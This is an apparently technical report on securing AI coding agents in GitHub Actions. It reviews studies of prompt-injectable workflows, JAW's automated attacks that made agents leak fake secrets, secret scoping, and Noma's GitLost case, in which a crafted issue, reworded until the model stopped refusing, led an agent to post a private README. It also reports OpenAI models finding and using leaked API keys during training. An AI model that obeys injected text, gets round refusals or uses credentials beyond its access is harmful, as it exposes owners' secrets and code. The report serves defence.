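Attackers could bypass some of the built-in checks. The Claude action lets owners allow particular bots, but it identified them only by name, so an attacker could register an app under an allowed name that nobody had taken. Wiz also found that an attacker could get Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, to act on the attacker's own pull request, so that the run appeared to come from Dependabot, which many projects allow. OpenAI removed Dependabot from the Codex action's trusted callers, and Anthropic clarified its documentation. TaintAWI evaluates a check from its settings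 in the workflow file, so it may have discounted some workflows that attackers could trigger with these methods.

More recent data suggest that most owners restrict access. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active repositories, chosen without regard to whether they used agents, and found 9,265 current agentic workflows. Of those triggered by issues or comments, 85 per cent restrict who can trigger them. But only 19 per cent declare the token's permissions, so the rest rely on the repository's default, which may be broad. Of the 327 workflows that use `pull_request_target`, only 55 per cent restrict who can start them. The researchers caution that their labels are not definitive security assessments, since a restriction in the file may not work as intended.

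### What the 3.7 per cent figure means

Dividing 496 by 13,392 gives 3.7 per cent, but this figure does not measure the share of workflows from which a stranger could steal a secret.

"Exploitable" often means that an outsider could cause an unwanted label or comment. In 391 of the 496 cases, the injected text could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label, comment or edit. In 307 it could influence a shell command or an agent's tool, but the researchers do not report how often an outsider could choose the command. They also did not count the workflows that would leak a valuable secret. The job in GitHub's summary template held only a GITHUB_TOKEN that could edit issues, read the code and query models.

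Before June 2026, code running in that job might also have reached a release job by poisoning the shared cache, as in Khan's attack on Cline. Wang and colleagues left cache poisoning out of their study.

TaintAWI's developers did not attack live workflows. *We cannot simulate AI security research*, an essay by GitInject's developers, criticizes this and argues that most of the reported flaws would probably fail in practice. An attacker would have to start the workflow, get text in front of the model, deceive the model and then do real damage with a short-lived token. The first objection is weak here because TaintAWI had already excluded workflows that strangers could not start. The doubts about the model and the token are more convincing, but the essay reports no tests of the 496 workflows.

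Wang and colleagues formally reported 85 of the flaws and received 26 responses. Maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the reported flaws, which is a little evidence that the flaws were worth fixing but does not prove that an attack would have succeeded.

The figure also leaves out some real flaws. The researchers reviewed 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI had not, and 13 were real flaws. Several thousand other alerts were neither raised by TaintAWI nor reviewed, and they probably included dozens more.

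TaintAWI's sample also included only workflows that call a published action by name, but a workflow can instead start an agent with an ordinary command. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that the share of new agentic workflows using a vendor's action fell from 73.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. A similar search today would therefore miss more than half of new agentic workflows.

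Even for published actions, the study's sample was far from complete. Wiz counted more than 12,000 public workflows that use the Claude Code Action, against 5,212 in the study. DevOps Actions' *AI Inference* (2025) lists 1,507 repositories that used `ai-inference` in November 2025, about twice the number of `ai-inference` workflows in the sample. The sample also contains no private repositories, where strangers cannot open issues but jobs may hold more valuable credentials.

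The true percentage could also be higher, because some of the 13,392 "agentic" workflows may contain no agent. The search covered every action the researchers had collected, apparently including the 301 that do not use a language model.

TaintAWI can also miss a vulnerable workflow if the agent fetches the issue text itself. Wang and colleagues recommend this design, in which the agent receives only the issue's number and uses a restricted command to fetch the text. This keeps the stranger's words out of the maintainer's instructions, but the agent still reads them and may obey them, as Daelman found with Claude.

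### Attacks on copies of real workflows

The other May 2026 study, *Comment And Control*, ran its attacks. Neil Fendley, Zhengyu Liu, Aonan Guan and colleagues gave it the same title as Guan's April report. They built a program called JAW and collected 112,568 GitHub workflows of all kinds from 55,684 active repositories. JAW hijacked 4,174 of the workflows, as well as eight of 9,154 templates for n8n, a service that automates business tasks.

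JAW first worked out what an outsider had to do to start the agent, such as beginning a comment with a particular word. The researchers then copied the repository into a private one, added fake secrets, and ran the workflow on their own machines. JAW recorded the exact prompt that reached the model and tested which commands the agent's restrictions allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used this information to write an attack and revised it after each failure.

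JAW counted an attempted theft as successful only if one of the fake secrets appeared somewhere an attacker could read it, such as a comment or commit. This is much better evidence than an attack path found in a workflow file. The paper describes nine GitHub workflows individually, including ones from Streamlit and Langflow, two popular tools for building applications. All nine leaked credentials, mainly repository tokens and keys for outside services. Fendley and colleagues do not break the 4,174 cases down by credential, so it is unclear how many owners could have lost a publishing key or a cloud login.

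They also compared JAW with two existing methods for getting models to break their rules. Both methods failed every time on the two test workflows that restricted the agent's tools. JAW succeeded on the same workflows after two to six attempts on average, because it had identified what the restrictions allowed. A workflow that resists generic attacks may therefore still fail against an attack written for it. The comparison used models from the Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families, which are now old, and newer models may resist better.

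By coincidence, 4,174 out of 112,568 is also 3.7 per cent. The two percentages should not be compared, because the studies counted different things:

| | TaintAWI | JAW |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows examined | 13,392 that use a published AI action | 112,568 of all kinds |
| Method | Reads the workflow file | Attacks a private copy |
| What counts | A stranger's text can influence an agent or a later script | An attack causes harm, usually by leaking a credential |
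| Attacks that need a maintainer to start the agent | Excluded | Included |
| Workflows found | 496 | 4,174 |

JAW's total is probably higher largely because it includes attacks that a stranger cannot carry out without a maintainer's help. Some of these use hidden instructions, as in Guan's test on Copilot, and others change the text after a maintainer has approved it. These attacks are still realistic.

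JAW's total may also be hard to generalise. It equals 7.5 hijackable workflows per 100 repositories, whereas Ogenrwot and colleagues found only about 4.7 agentic workflows of any kind per 100. Part of the gap may be because they left out projects with fewer than 300 commits, as they found that agents were more common in newer projects. JAW's sample included only repositories that had workflows. It may still have contained an unusually large number of agents, so applying its rate to all of GitHub would probably give too high an estimate.

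The private copies may also have differed from the originals. Fendley and colleagues do not report whether the copies withheld secrets from fork pull requests, as GitHub does by default. If the copies did not, some of the attacks through pull requests would fail on the real repositories.

The hijacked workflows relied on only 15 widely used actions in total, so fixing one action can protect many projects. When Fendley and colleagues wrote their paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations.

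## Scoping secrets per job

On 31 March 2026, the workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran malware in version 1.14.1 of axios, a popular JavaScript library for making web requests that an attacker had compromised. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate that identified ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and other programs as genuine, and to OpenAI's credentials for notarization, Apple's check on Mac software. Anyone who stole both could have passed off their own program as OpenAI's.

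No coding agent was involved, but a hijacked agent would be in much the same position as the altered library, since both run on a machine that handles a valuable secret at some point in the job.

### Why OpenAI thought the certificate was safe

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It based this on when the malware ran, how the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and "other mitigating factors". It did not publish the steps, but the most likely explanation is that the malware finished before the certificate arrived.

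The order of steps helps against malware that searches the machine once and stops, but not against a program that keeps running in the background until a later step receives the secret, or one that replaces the signing tool. The runner may also hold a later step's secret in memory from the start of the job, and the tj-actions malware searched the runner's memory. OpenAI sensibly treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

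Replacing the certificate took weeks. OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate and found no sign of misuse. Revoking the old certificate immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps, so the company gave users until 8 May to update. Other organisations also ran the malicious version of axios. SecurityWeek reports that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines.

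OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow that referred to an action by a movable tag and had no `minimumReleaseAge`, a package manager setting that rejects versions published too recently. A one-day minimum would also have blocked the unauthorised version of Cline, which was on npm for about eight hours.

GitHub (2026) has since made it easier to fix the tag problem. Since October, a project has been able to keep a lockfile that records the exact commit of each action, including actions called by other actions, which ordinary pinning misses. Both measures make it harder for malicious code to get into a job, but they do not limit what it can take once inside.

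OpenAI also began hardening the credentials in its pipelines, but it had not finished when the TanStack malware spread in May. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware reached two employees' computers that did not yet have the new package settings. The attacker took some credentials from source code repositories that those employees could access. These repositories also contained signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced its certificates again, five weeks after announcing the first replacement. Restricting a certificate to one job does not protect copies stored elsewhere, such as in a repository.

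### The levels at which an owner can limit a secret

An owner can limit a secret by where GitHub stores it (the first three rows below) and by which jobs and steps receive it.

| Level | Where the secret is available | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Repositories the owner selects | The organisation's access policy |
| Repository | Any workflow in the repository that references it | Control over who can edit workflow files |
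| Environment | Jobs that name the environment | Approvals, and rules on branches and tags |
| Job | Every step of one job | A separate machine |
| Step | The step that the workflow file passes it to | Nothing that stops hostile code in the same job |

GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can effectively read all its secrets, because they can add a workflow that references them. The wfx attacker used stolen tokens to do this.

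An environment can prevent this. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the environment's owner can restrict it to certain branches or tags and name up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve a job before it proceeds. GitHub says it reads organisation and repository secrets when a run is queued but reads environment secrets only when the job starts, so a job waiting for approval does not yet have any environment secrets that could leak.

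GitHub's March 2026 roadmap proposed a finer control called scoped secrets. An owner could tie a secret to a particular workflow file, and a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive it. GitHub also planned to stop giving everyone with write access the right to manage secrets. It aimed to release both changes within about six months.

The GITHUB_TOKEN needs its own limits because every job gets one. GitHub made the token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories (Houwing, 2026, *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*). Older ones may still have the broad default. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists unnecessary write permissions among the causes of an attack in which someone extracted an npm token through a flaw in a workflow of the build tool Nx.

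### Why the job is the smallest safe unit

On GitHub's own runners, each job gets a new virtual machine, which GitHub discards afterwards. An attacker who controls one job can therefore reach another only through something the second job loads, such as a cache entry or an output.

Steps within a job have no such separation. Passing an npm token only to the publishing step still prevents some accidents. For example, if a test crashes and prints all its environment variables, the token won't be among them. But as in the signing job, hostile code in an earlier step can replace the program that will receive the token.

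Self-hosted runners weaken the isolation between jobs because several jobs may use the same machine. GitHub notes that one job could read a secret from another's command line or leave files in a shared folder. It says public repositories should almost never use self-hosted runners. Environment approvals do not fix this, since an approved job may still run on a machine that an earlier job has compromised.

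### Granite

Granite, the research system that Moazen and colleagues built, tries to give each step its own permissions without splitting the job. It keeps the real GITHUB_TOKEN away from the steps:

1. When a job arrives, Granite's modified runner sends the token to a controller in a separate container.
2. Before each step, the controller creates a random identifier. The step receives this identifier wherever it would normally have received the token.
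3. The step's requests to GitHub pass through the controller, which works out the permission each request needs from its method and address. Reading a pull request needs read access, for example, while approving one needs write access.
4. If the step's policy allows the request, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards it. Otherwise it rejects the request.
5. When the step ends, the controller cancels the identifier and the runner stops any processes the step left behind.

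A step cannot use the identifier to access GitHub directly, because GitHub does not recognise it. Granite also blocks steps from reading the runner's memory, even when they have administrator rights inside its container.

Granite can draft the policy in observation mode by recording the permissions each step uses. The owner then reviews the list before enforcing it. This review matters because the list also includes requests from any action that is already malicious during this period.

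Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and estimated that in 46.3 per cent, at least one step had a permission that only another step needed. Many of these permissions were harmless. When the researchers ran 39 jobs, 38 had excess permissions, but only 14 did after they excluded permission to read what anyone can already see in a public repository.

In the security test, the researchers planted malicious code in actions used by ten jobs, including two from the axios project. All ten attacks worked on GitHub's ordinary runner, and Granite stopped them all. Some attacks also tried to steal the real token, reuse another step's identifier or bypass the controller. In a larger set of 42 jobs, an average of six steps per job had write access and only one needed it, so Granite could remove that access from about 83 per cent of those steps.

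Granite made steps 7.9 per cent slower on average when enforcing a policy and 16.5 per cent slower in observation mode. Of 48 jobs tested for compatibility, 39 worked with and without Granite, eight failed both ways, and one failed only with Granite because it needed a form of Docker access that could have exposed the controller. However, the researchers excluded jobs that needed third-party secrets, which probably ruled out many release jobs.

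Granite would be useful for an agent that posts comments. If an attacker persuaded the agent to publish its GITHUB_TOKEN, the comment would contain an identifier that works only through the controller and only until the step ends. But Granite protects no other credential, so the agent could still publish its model API key, and hostile code could still steal an npm token or request an OIDC token. A malicious step can also alter files that a later step has permission to commit.

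Granite also requires a self-hosted runner, which conflicts with npm's OIDC publishing system. *npm Trusted PublishingでOIDCを使ってトークンレスでCIからnpmパッケージを公開する* (azu, 2025) lists support only for runners hosted by GitHub and GitLab. A project might therefore have to choose between Granite and short-lived npm access for its release job.

### A redesigned triage and release pipeline

Moazen and colleagues considered putting every step in a separate job but thought it would make workflows too hard to maintain. A project with a triage agent can get most of the benefit with just a few jobs. In the following example, the agent chooses a label for each new issue, and a second job applies it. The action `example/triage-agent` stands for any agent that can return its answer as an output, and `COMMIT` stands for a full commit hash.

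```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: {}   # No permissions unless a job declares them
jobs:
  triage:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.agent.outputs.label }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - id: agent
        uses: example/triage-agent@COMMIT
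        with:
          api_key: ${{ secrets.TRIAGE_MODEL_KEY }}
          issue: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
  apply:
    needs: triage
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.triage.outputs.label }}
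        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|feature|question)
              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *)
              echo "Label not on the list"; exit 1 ;;
          esac
```

The `apply` job has write access to issues but runs no model and never reads the issue's text. It accepts only three labels. The issue number comes from GitHub, not from the agent, so a hijacked agent cannot relabel a different issue. The error message omits the rejected label because an attacker might have put a secret in it, and the log may be public.

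This works because the second job can check a label against a fixed list. If the agent also writes replies, the second job cannot check them this way, and a reply could contain an encoded key. A project could write a few standard replies in advance and let the agent choose among them. A maintainer would have to read any longer reply before the second job posts it.

The release workflow shares nothing with the agent:

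```yaml
on:
  push:
    tags: ['v*']
permissions: {}
jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      # No cache: npm downloads every dependency again
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
      - run: npm pack
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@COMMIT
        with:
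          name: package
          path: '*.tgz'
  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm-release   # Waits for a reviewer
    permissions:
      id-token: write          # Can request an OIDC token
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@COMMIT
        with:
          name: package
      - run: npm publish ./*.tgz
```

The `build` job installs and runs other people's code but cannot publish. The `publish` job, which only uploads the finished package, can get short-lived npm access through OIDC. A malicious dependency that runs during the build can still tamper with that package, but it cannot take a publishing credential or release a different package on its own.

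The owner also has to configure the `npm-release` environment outside these files, with a required reviewer and a rule that admits only version tags. On npm, the owner should register both this workflow and this environment as the package's trusted publisher. Otherwise, someone who could edit the workflow might delete the `environment` line and publish without approval.

The table compares this design with a pipeline like Cline's, in which the triage agent has a shell and the release job loads a shared cache and holds a long-lived npm token. It assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent.

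| What the attacker wants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Change issues | Edit any issue and post any text | Choose one of three labels for the new issue |
| Use the GITHUB_TOKEN | Write access to issues | Read access to code and issues |
| Alter a release | Plant files in the shared cache (possible until June 2026) | No route through the cache, because the release job does not load it |
| Publish to npm | Steal a long-lived token from the release job | No stored token, and publishing needs approval |
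| Use the model API key | Steal it | Steal it |

Separate jobs are not enough if they share a cache, as TanStack's did. Before the May attack, its maintainers had split trusted and untrusted work into different jobs, as they explained in a workflow file comment quoted in SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target*.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Microsoft recommends that agentic workflows follow Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which combines Willison's lethal trifecta with a similarly named rule for the Chromium browser project. Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and the ability to change state or communicate externally (C).

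If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. Alternatively, the work can continue in a new session with an empty context window, so that the attacker's text doesn't carry over.

Meta's example is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. It has properties B and C, so its operators filter out material from untrusted authors. The default write-access checks in the Claude Code and Codex actions do something similar.

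The triage agent in the redesigned pipeline must read strangers' issues, so it always has property A. The redesign removes its publishing route and its write access to issues, but the agent still has a model API key and can send data out through the network or the public log. Strictly speaking, it breaks the rule until the owner removes either the key or both of those ways out. With the redesign, the worst likely outcome is a stolen model key instead of a malicious software release.

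Meta acknowledges that following the rule does not make an agent safe. A person may approve a harmful action without reading it, and an agent can cause trouble by mistake. The rule also treats each property as present or absent, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a particular credential could do. For example, a key with a $20 limit and a key to a production database both count as access to something sensitive.

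### Limiting damage from a stolen model key

The agent's job needs some way to call a model. If it uses a key, an attacker who steals that key can use or sell it long after the job ends. Guan's tests showed that Claude and Gemini agents could be made to post their own keys in public comments.

One solution is a proxy, a separate program that holds the key and adds it to the agent's requests, much as Granite's controller does with the GITHUB_TOKEN. A hijacked agent could still waste the owner's money during the job, but it could not steal the key. The proxy has to run where the agent cannot read its memory or files, so running it as another process on the same machine offers little protection if the agent has a shell and administrator rights.

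A simpler option is for the owner to create a key for this one workflow and cap its spending, so that a thief can't run up a large bill. GitHub has added budget controls to its system for running agents in workflows, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). But a low limit makes the agent easier to disable. At the $1.11 per attack that Isbarov and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.7, about 18 pull requests would use up a $20 budget.

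### OIDC permission in the wrong job

Replacing stored keys with OIDC can create a new problem if the owner grants `id-token: write` to a whole workflow. Every job in it, including the agent's, can then request an identity token. RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's action started from a job that read issues and used this permission to gain write access to the repository.

The cloud provider or registry must also check which job the token came from. GitHub says that a provider can accept or refuse a token based on its organisation, repository, workflow or user. A cloud role that trusts the entire repository would accept tokens from both the triage job and the release job. The owner should restrict the role's policy to the release workflow and, where the provider allows it, to the protected environment.

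In September 2026, npm introduced a more limited kind of stored token for projects that cannot yet publish through OIDC. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) explains that this token can submit a new version for staged publishing but not release it. The token can still change which existing version a label such as `latest` refers to, so a thief might direct users to an old version with a known flaw. npm aims to end direct publishing with tokens that bypass the second login factor by January 2027.

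### What approvals cost

In the redesigned pipeline, the agent sorts issues without approval, and a maintainer approves only releases. That is a small burden for a project that publishes once a month. A project with nightly releases, as Cline had, would need an approval every day, and its maintainers would probably start approving releases without checking them. Such a project may do better to publish nightly builds automatically under a separate package name.

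Approvals are also easy to weaken. GitHub lets administrators bypass them by default, and the person who started a release can approve it unless the owner forbids self-review. A project that forbids self-review needs at least two active maintainers. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, so a small company with private code may need a more expensive plan.

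An environment can instead delay a job by up to 30 days. A delay of a few hours requires no one's attention and gives maintainers time to notice an unintended release, but it also holds up urgent security fixes.

The reviewer may also miss a malicious dependency in the build, because GitHub shows that a job is waiting but the request would not make the dependency obvious. Approval works best against releases that nobody planned. It would have given the maintainers of elementary-data, for example, a chance to ask why a new version was waiting when none of them had tagged one.

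### Misuse without an attacker

An agent could also misuse a secret by mistake, perhaps by printing a key while it investigates a failed login. A brief search found no public reports of this happening in a CI/CD pipeline. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because an owner who finds a key in a log can replace it without telling anyone.

The closest known case comes from model training. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys and used them. No attacker had told them to. An agent in a build job might likewise look for other credentials when the one it was given does not work, and it would find more of them in a job that also deploys the software.

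Since November 2026, GitHub (2026) has offered a preview of secret scanning for workflow logs. It checks each log after the run ends and alerts the owner if it finds text in a known credential format. The scan should catch many keys that an agent prints by accident, since these normally appear in their original format. The alert comes too late to protect a GITHUB_TOKEN, which has expired by then, but it lets the owner replace a longer-lived key.

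## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool from GitHub, generates the jobs that act on an agent's answers and keeps them separate from the agent, so maintainers don't have to write those jobs themselves. By default, the agent receives no repository secrets and cannot write to the repository. In July 2026, the security company Noma nevertheless showed that a stranger's issue could lead such an agent to publish text from a private repository.

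### From a Markdown file to a workflow

A developer describes the task in plain English in a Markdown file, with a header that sets the trigger, tools and permissions. The developer chooses the agent, such as Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow and, where it can, pins each action to a commit hash.

*GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GitHub released a technical preview of Agentic Workflows in February 2026, a public preview in June and the finished product on 28 October. Any repository on github.com can use it, but GitHub has not disclosed how many do. GitHub recommends it for tasks that need interpretation, such as sorting issues, and advises projects to keep using conventional workflows for builds and deployments.

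### Where the agent's credentials are

GitHub writes in *Under the hood* (2026) that it wanted agents to have "zero access to secrets". The agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the runner. It needs a key to call its model and a token to read issues and code, but programs in other containers hold both. A proxy adds the model key to the agent's requests. A gateway runs GitHub's MCP server, which uses the token to fetch an issue or a file and passes back only the text.

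This should prevent the thefts that Guan demonstrated, in which agents posted their own keys and tokens. But a hijacked agent can still use the credentials while the job runs. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that the proxy is not a barrier against code already running in the agent's container. The gateway will also fetch any file that its token and settings allow.

The agent can also read much of the runner's file system from inside the container, because coding tasks need the compilers and other tools installed there. GitHub hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them, but a credential in any folder it overlooked would remain readable.

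A firewall lets the agent connect only to domains on a list. The author can add domains, for example so the agent can download Python packages.

### How the agent's comment reaches GitHub

The agent cannot post a comment directly. It has to go through what GitHub calls safe outputs:

1. The agent submits the text of its comment, and the job saves it to a file.
2. Before the job uploads its files, a program searches them for the secrets that the workflow uses and masks any it finds.
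3. A second job, which has no write access, gives the saved text to another AI agent to inspect. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code among the things it looks for.
4. If the text passes, a third job removes links to unapproved sites and posts the comment, using a token with write access to issues.

The author decides which kinds of changes the agent may request and how many. An agent that is only allowed to comment cannot open a pull request, even if a stranger tells it to.

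The inspection in the third step is the least predictable part because it depends on a model's judgement. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the workflow, so an argument that deceives the first agent may also deceive the second. Workflow authors can add a conventional scanner that searches for credentials.

They can also set the inspection to warn instead of block. A comment on GitHub's *feat* (2026), a change to the tool's own code, describes a run in which the inspection produced no result. The workflow opened a pull request anyway, with a notice that someone had to review it.

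A workflow author can also bypass safe outputs. InfoQ notes that the protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. According to GitHub, an author can also grant `id-token: write`, and the compiler only issues a reminder to check which tokens the cloud provider accepts.

### The GitLost demonstration

In *GitLost*, Levi describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

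Levi, a researcher at Noma, opened an issue in a public repository. The issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation then assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files of two repositories, one public and one private, and posted their contents in a comment that anyone could read.

Noma ran the demonstration on its own repositories, and nobody has publicly reported an attacker using the method. An attacker would have needed someone or something else to assign the issue, since strangers normally cannot. This is a modest obstacle in an organisation that assigns new issues automatically, and Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers.

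The attacker would have to name a private repository or get the agent to find one. That may not be difficult, because the agent's default tools include code search.

The basic method was known by May 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious issue could make a user's agent leak private repositories through GitHub's MCP server. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) advised users to give their assistants access only to the repositories they needed.

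### Whether organisation-wide access was a default

Whoever set up the workflow had to grant it access to other private repositories. According to GitHub, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones by default. Reading another private repository requires a personal access token or a GitHub App with access to it, so the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN could not have opened the private README.

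Levi therefore overstates the problem when he writes that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that uses the product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) more accurately blames the configuration.

But GitHub made it easy to grant too much. Its instructions for creating the token offer "All repositories" as an option. Once the author has added a token, a setting called `allowed-repos` determines which repositories the agent may read with it. If the author leaves that setting out, it defaults to every repository the token can open. A workflow with this weakness might contain:

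```yaml
tools:
  github:
    # Unsafe: this token can read the whole organisation
    github-token: ${{ secrets.ORG_READ_TOKEN }}
    # allowed-repos is missing, so it defaults to "all"
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
```

This access may not be visible in the author's Markdown file. If the owner stores a token under the name `GH_AW_GITHUB_MCP_SERVER_TOKEN`, the product uses it even if the token isn't listed in the file. Someone reviewing the file could reasonably conclude that the agent has only the default access.

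An agent that answers questions about one public project doesn't need the extra token:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    # Safer: the agent can read only this repository
    allowed-repos: current
    # Allows the agent to read issues from strangers
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
```

A stranger could still hijack this agent and make it post nonsense, but its GitHub tools could no longer fetch anything the stranger couldn't already read.

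Some agents need access to several repositories, for example to check whether a bug in a public library affects a private product. The owner can list those repositories by name in `allowed-repos` and create a token that covers only them. Doing both is better because the token's limits still apply if someone later changes the setting. An agent with such access should not also reply to strangers in public.

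### Why the safeguards allowed the comment

Levi writes that GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this kind of leak. He tried variations of his request until one led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing. His account suggests that the barrier he bypassed was the model's own tendency to refuse.

Of GitHub's documented safeguards, the inspection before posting had the best chance of stopping the comment, because it checks for signs of prompt injection as well as leaked secrets. But those secrets are mainly keys, tokens and other credentials. A README file contains ordinary prose, which may not show that it came from a private repository. To recognize the leak from the text, the inspection would need information about where the agent had found it.

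The other safeguards were unlikely to stop it. The author had permitted comments, so posting one broke no rule. The comment went to GitHub, which the firewall allowed. Secret masking matches only the exact values of secrets the workflow uses.

GitHub also filters untrusted text with a feature called integrity filtering. On public repositories, this feature by default removes issues and comments from people who are not owners, members or collaborators before GitHub's tools pass text to the agent. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), this became automatic on 17 March. Four days later, GitHub fixed a gap that had exempted public repositories if the workflow logged in through a GitHub App, one of the two ways to give an agent access to other private repositories.

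The filter applies to what the agent's GitHub tools return, so it can miss a stranger's issue, the starting point of GitLost, if the workflow puts the issue's text directly into the prompt. The filter would also have treated the test issue's author as trusted if that person belonged to Noma's organisation. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of what a hijacked agent can disclose than of what a complete outsider can do.

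Many public projects will have to turn the filter off. GitHub tells workflow authors to set `min-integrity: none` for triage workflows that need to see everyone's issues. Maintainers can instead approve individual issues with a label, but they then have to read each one before the agent does.

The filter would not have blocked the private README either. It checks whether text comes from a trusted source, and it treats everything in a private repository as trusted, so a confidential document written by an employee would pass.

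### What the attacker could and could not take

GitHub's home page for the product explains the product's defences using Willison's lethal trifecta. GitHub's diagram defines private data as "secrets and credentials", which the sandbox keeps away from the agent, but Willison's argument covers any private data an agent can read. Keeping a publishing token out of the agent's job does not protect a private file that the agent's tools can open, and permission to comment is enough to disclose that file.

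Private source code can also contain credentials. Developers sometimes save a database password or cloud key in a repository because they expect only colleagues to see it, as OpenAI did with its signing certificates. If a hijacked agent posted a file containing such a key, secret masking would probably miss the key because the workflow never used it as a secret. The AI inspection or an added scanner might catch it, unless the agent had disguised it, as Copilot did in Guan's test.

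The design limited the damage in Noma's test. The agent posted two files, but not the token used to read them. An attacker with that token could have copied every repository it covered until the owner revoked it. To get more data through the agent, an attacker would have to hijack it again or make it post more in one run. Each attempt would leave a public comment and a log that the owner might notice.

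The attacker also gained no way to change code or publish a release. By contrast, Cline's triage agent could run any command on a runner that shared a cache with the release job. But Noma did not try to break out of the container, so its test does not show how well the credentials are protected against a direct attack.

Requiring a person's approval before the posting job runs could also have stopped the leak, if the reviewer recognised the private text. For an agent that answers dozens of issues a day, a narrower token takes less work and is more reliable than approving each reply.

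### GitHub's response

GitHub had warned of this kind of leak in its March article, saying that a hijacked agent might hide secrets in public comments. It also promised further controls "in the coming months" that would distinguish between public and private repositories.

When Noma published its findings, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not documented the flaw, that no code fix existed, and that Noma believed code could not fix it. Noma is probably right about prompt injection itself, but a program can block an agent from reading private repositories if it will comment in a public one, without evaluating any text.

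GitHub was already building controls of this kind. On 12 July, six days after Noma's article, it merged a change that lets authors opt out of two protections against moving private data to public places. One appears to restrict the agent to public repositories, and the other depends on whether a tool writes to a public place. GitHub's description of the change does not mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification had already defined both protections, so the work may have begun before Noma published.

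Authors can exempt particular tools from the second protection or turn off both protections with one setting. The compiler rejects that setting in strict mode, which is on by default. An author who needs an agent to move information from private repositories to public ones can still turn off strict mode, but the workflow then depends again on the token's limits and the inspection before posting.

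The October release added the option to run agents in small virtual machines, which are harder to escape than containers. That would not have helped against GitLost, because the agent used only the tools its author had given it. According to Rojas, the release also added enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. These address the GitLost problem more directly.
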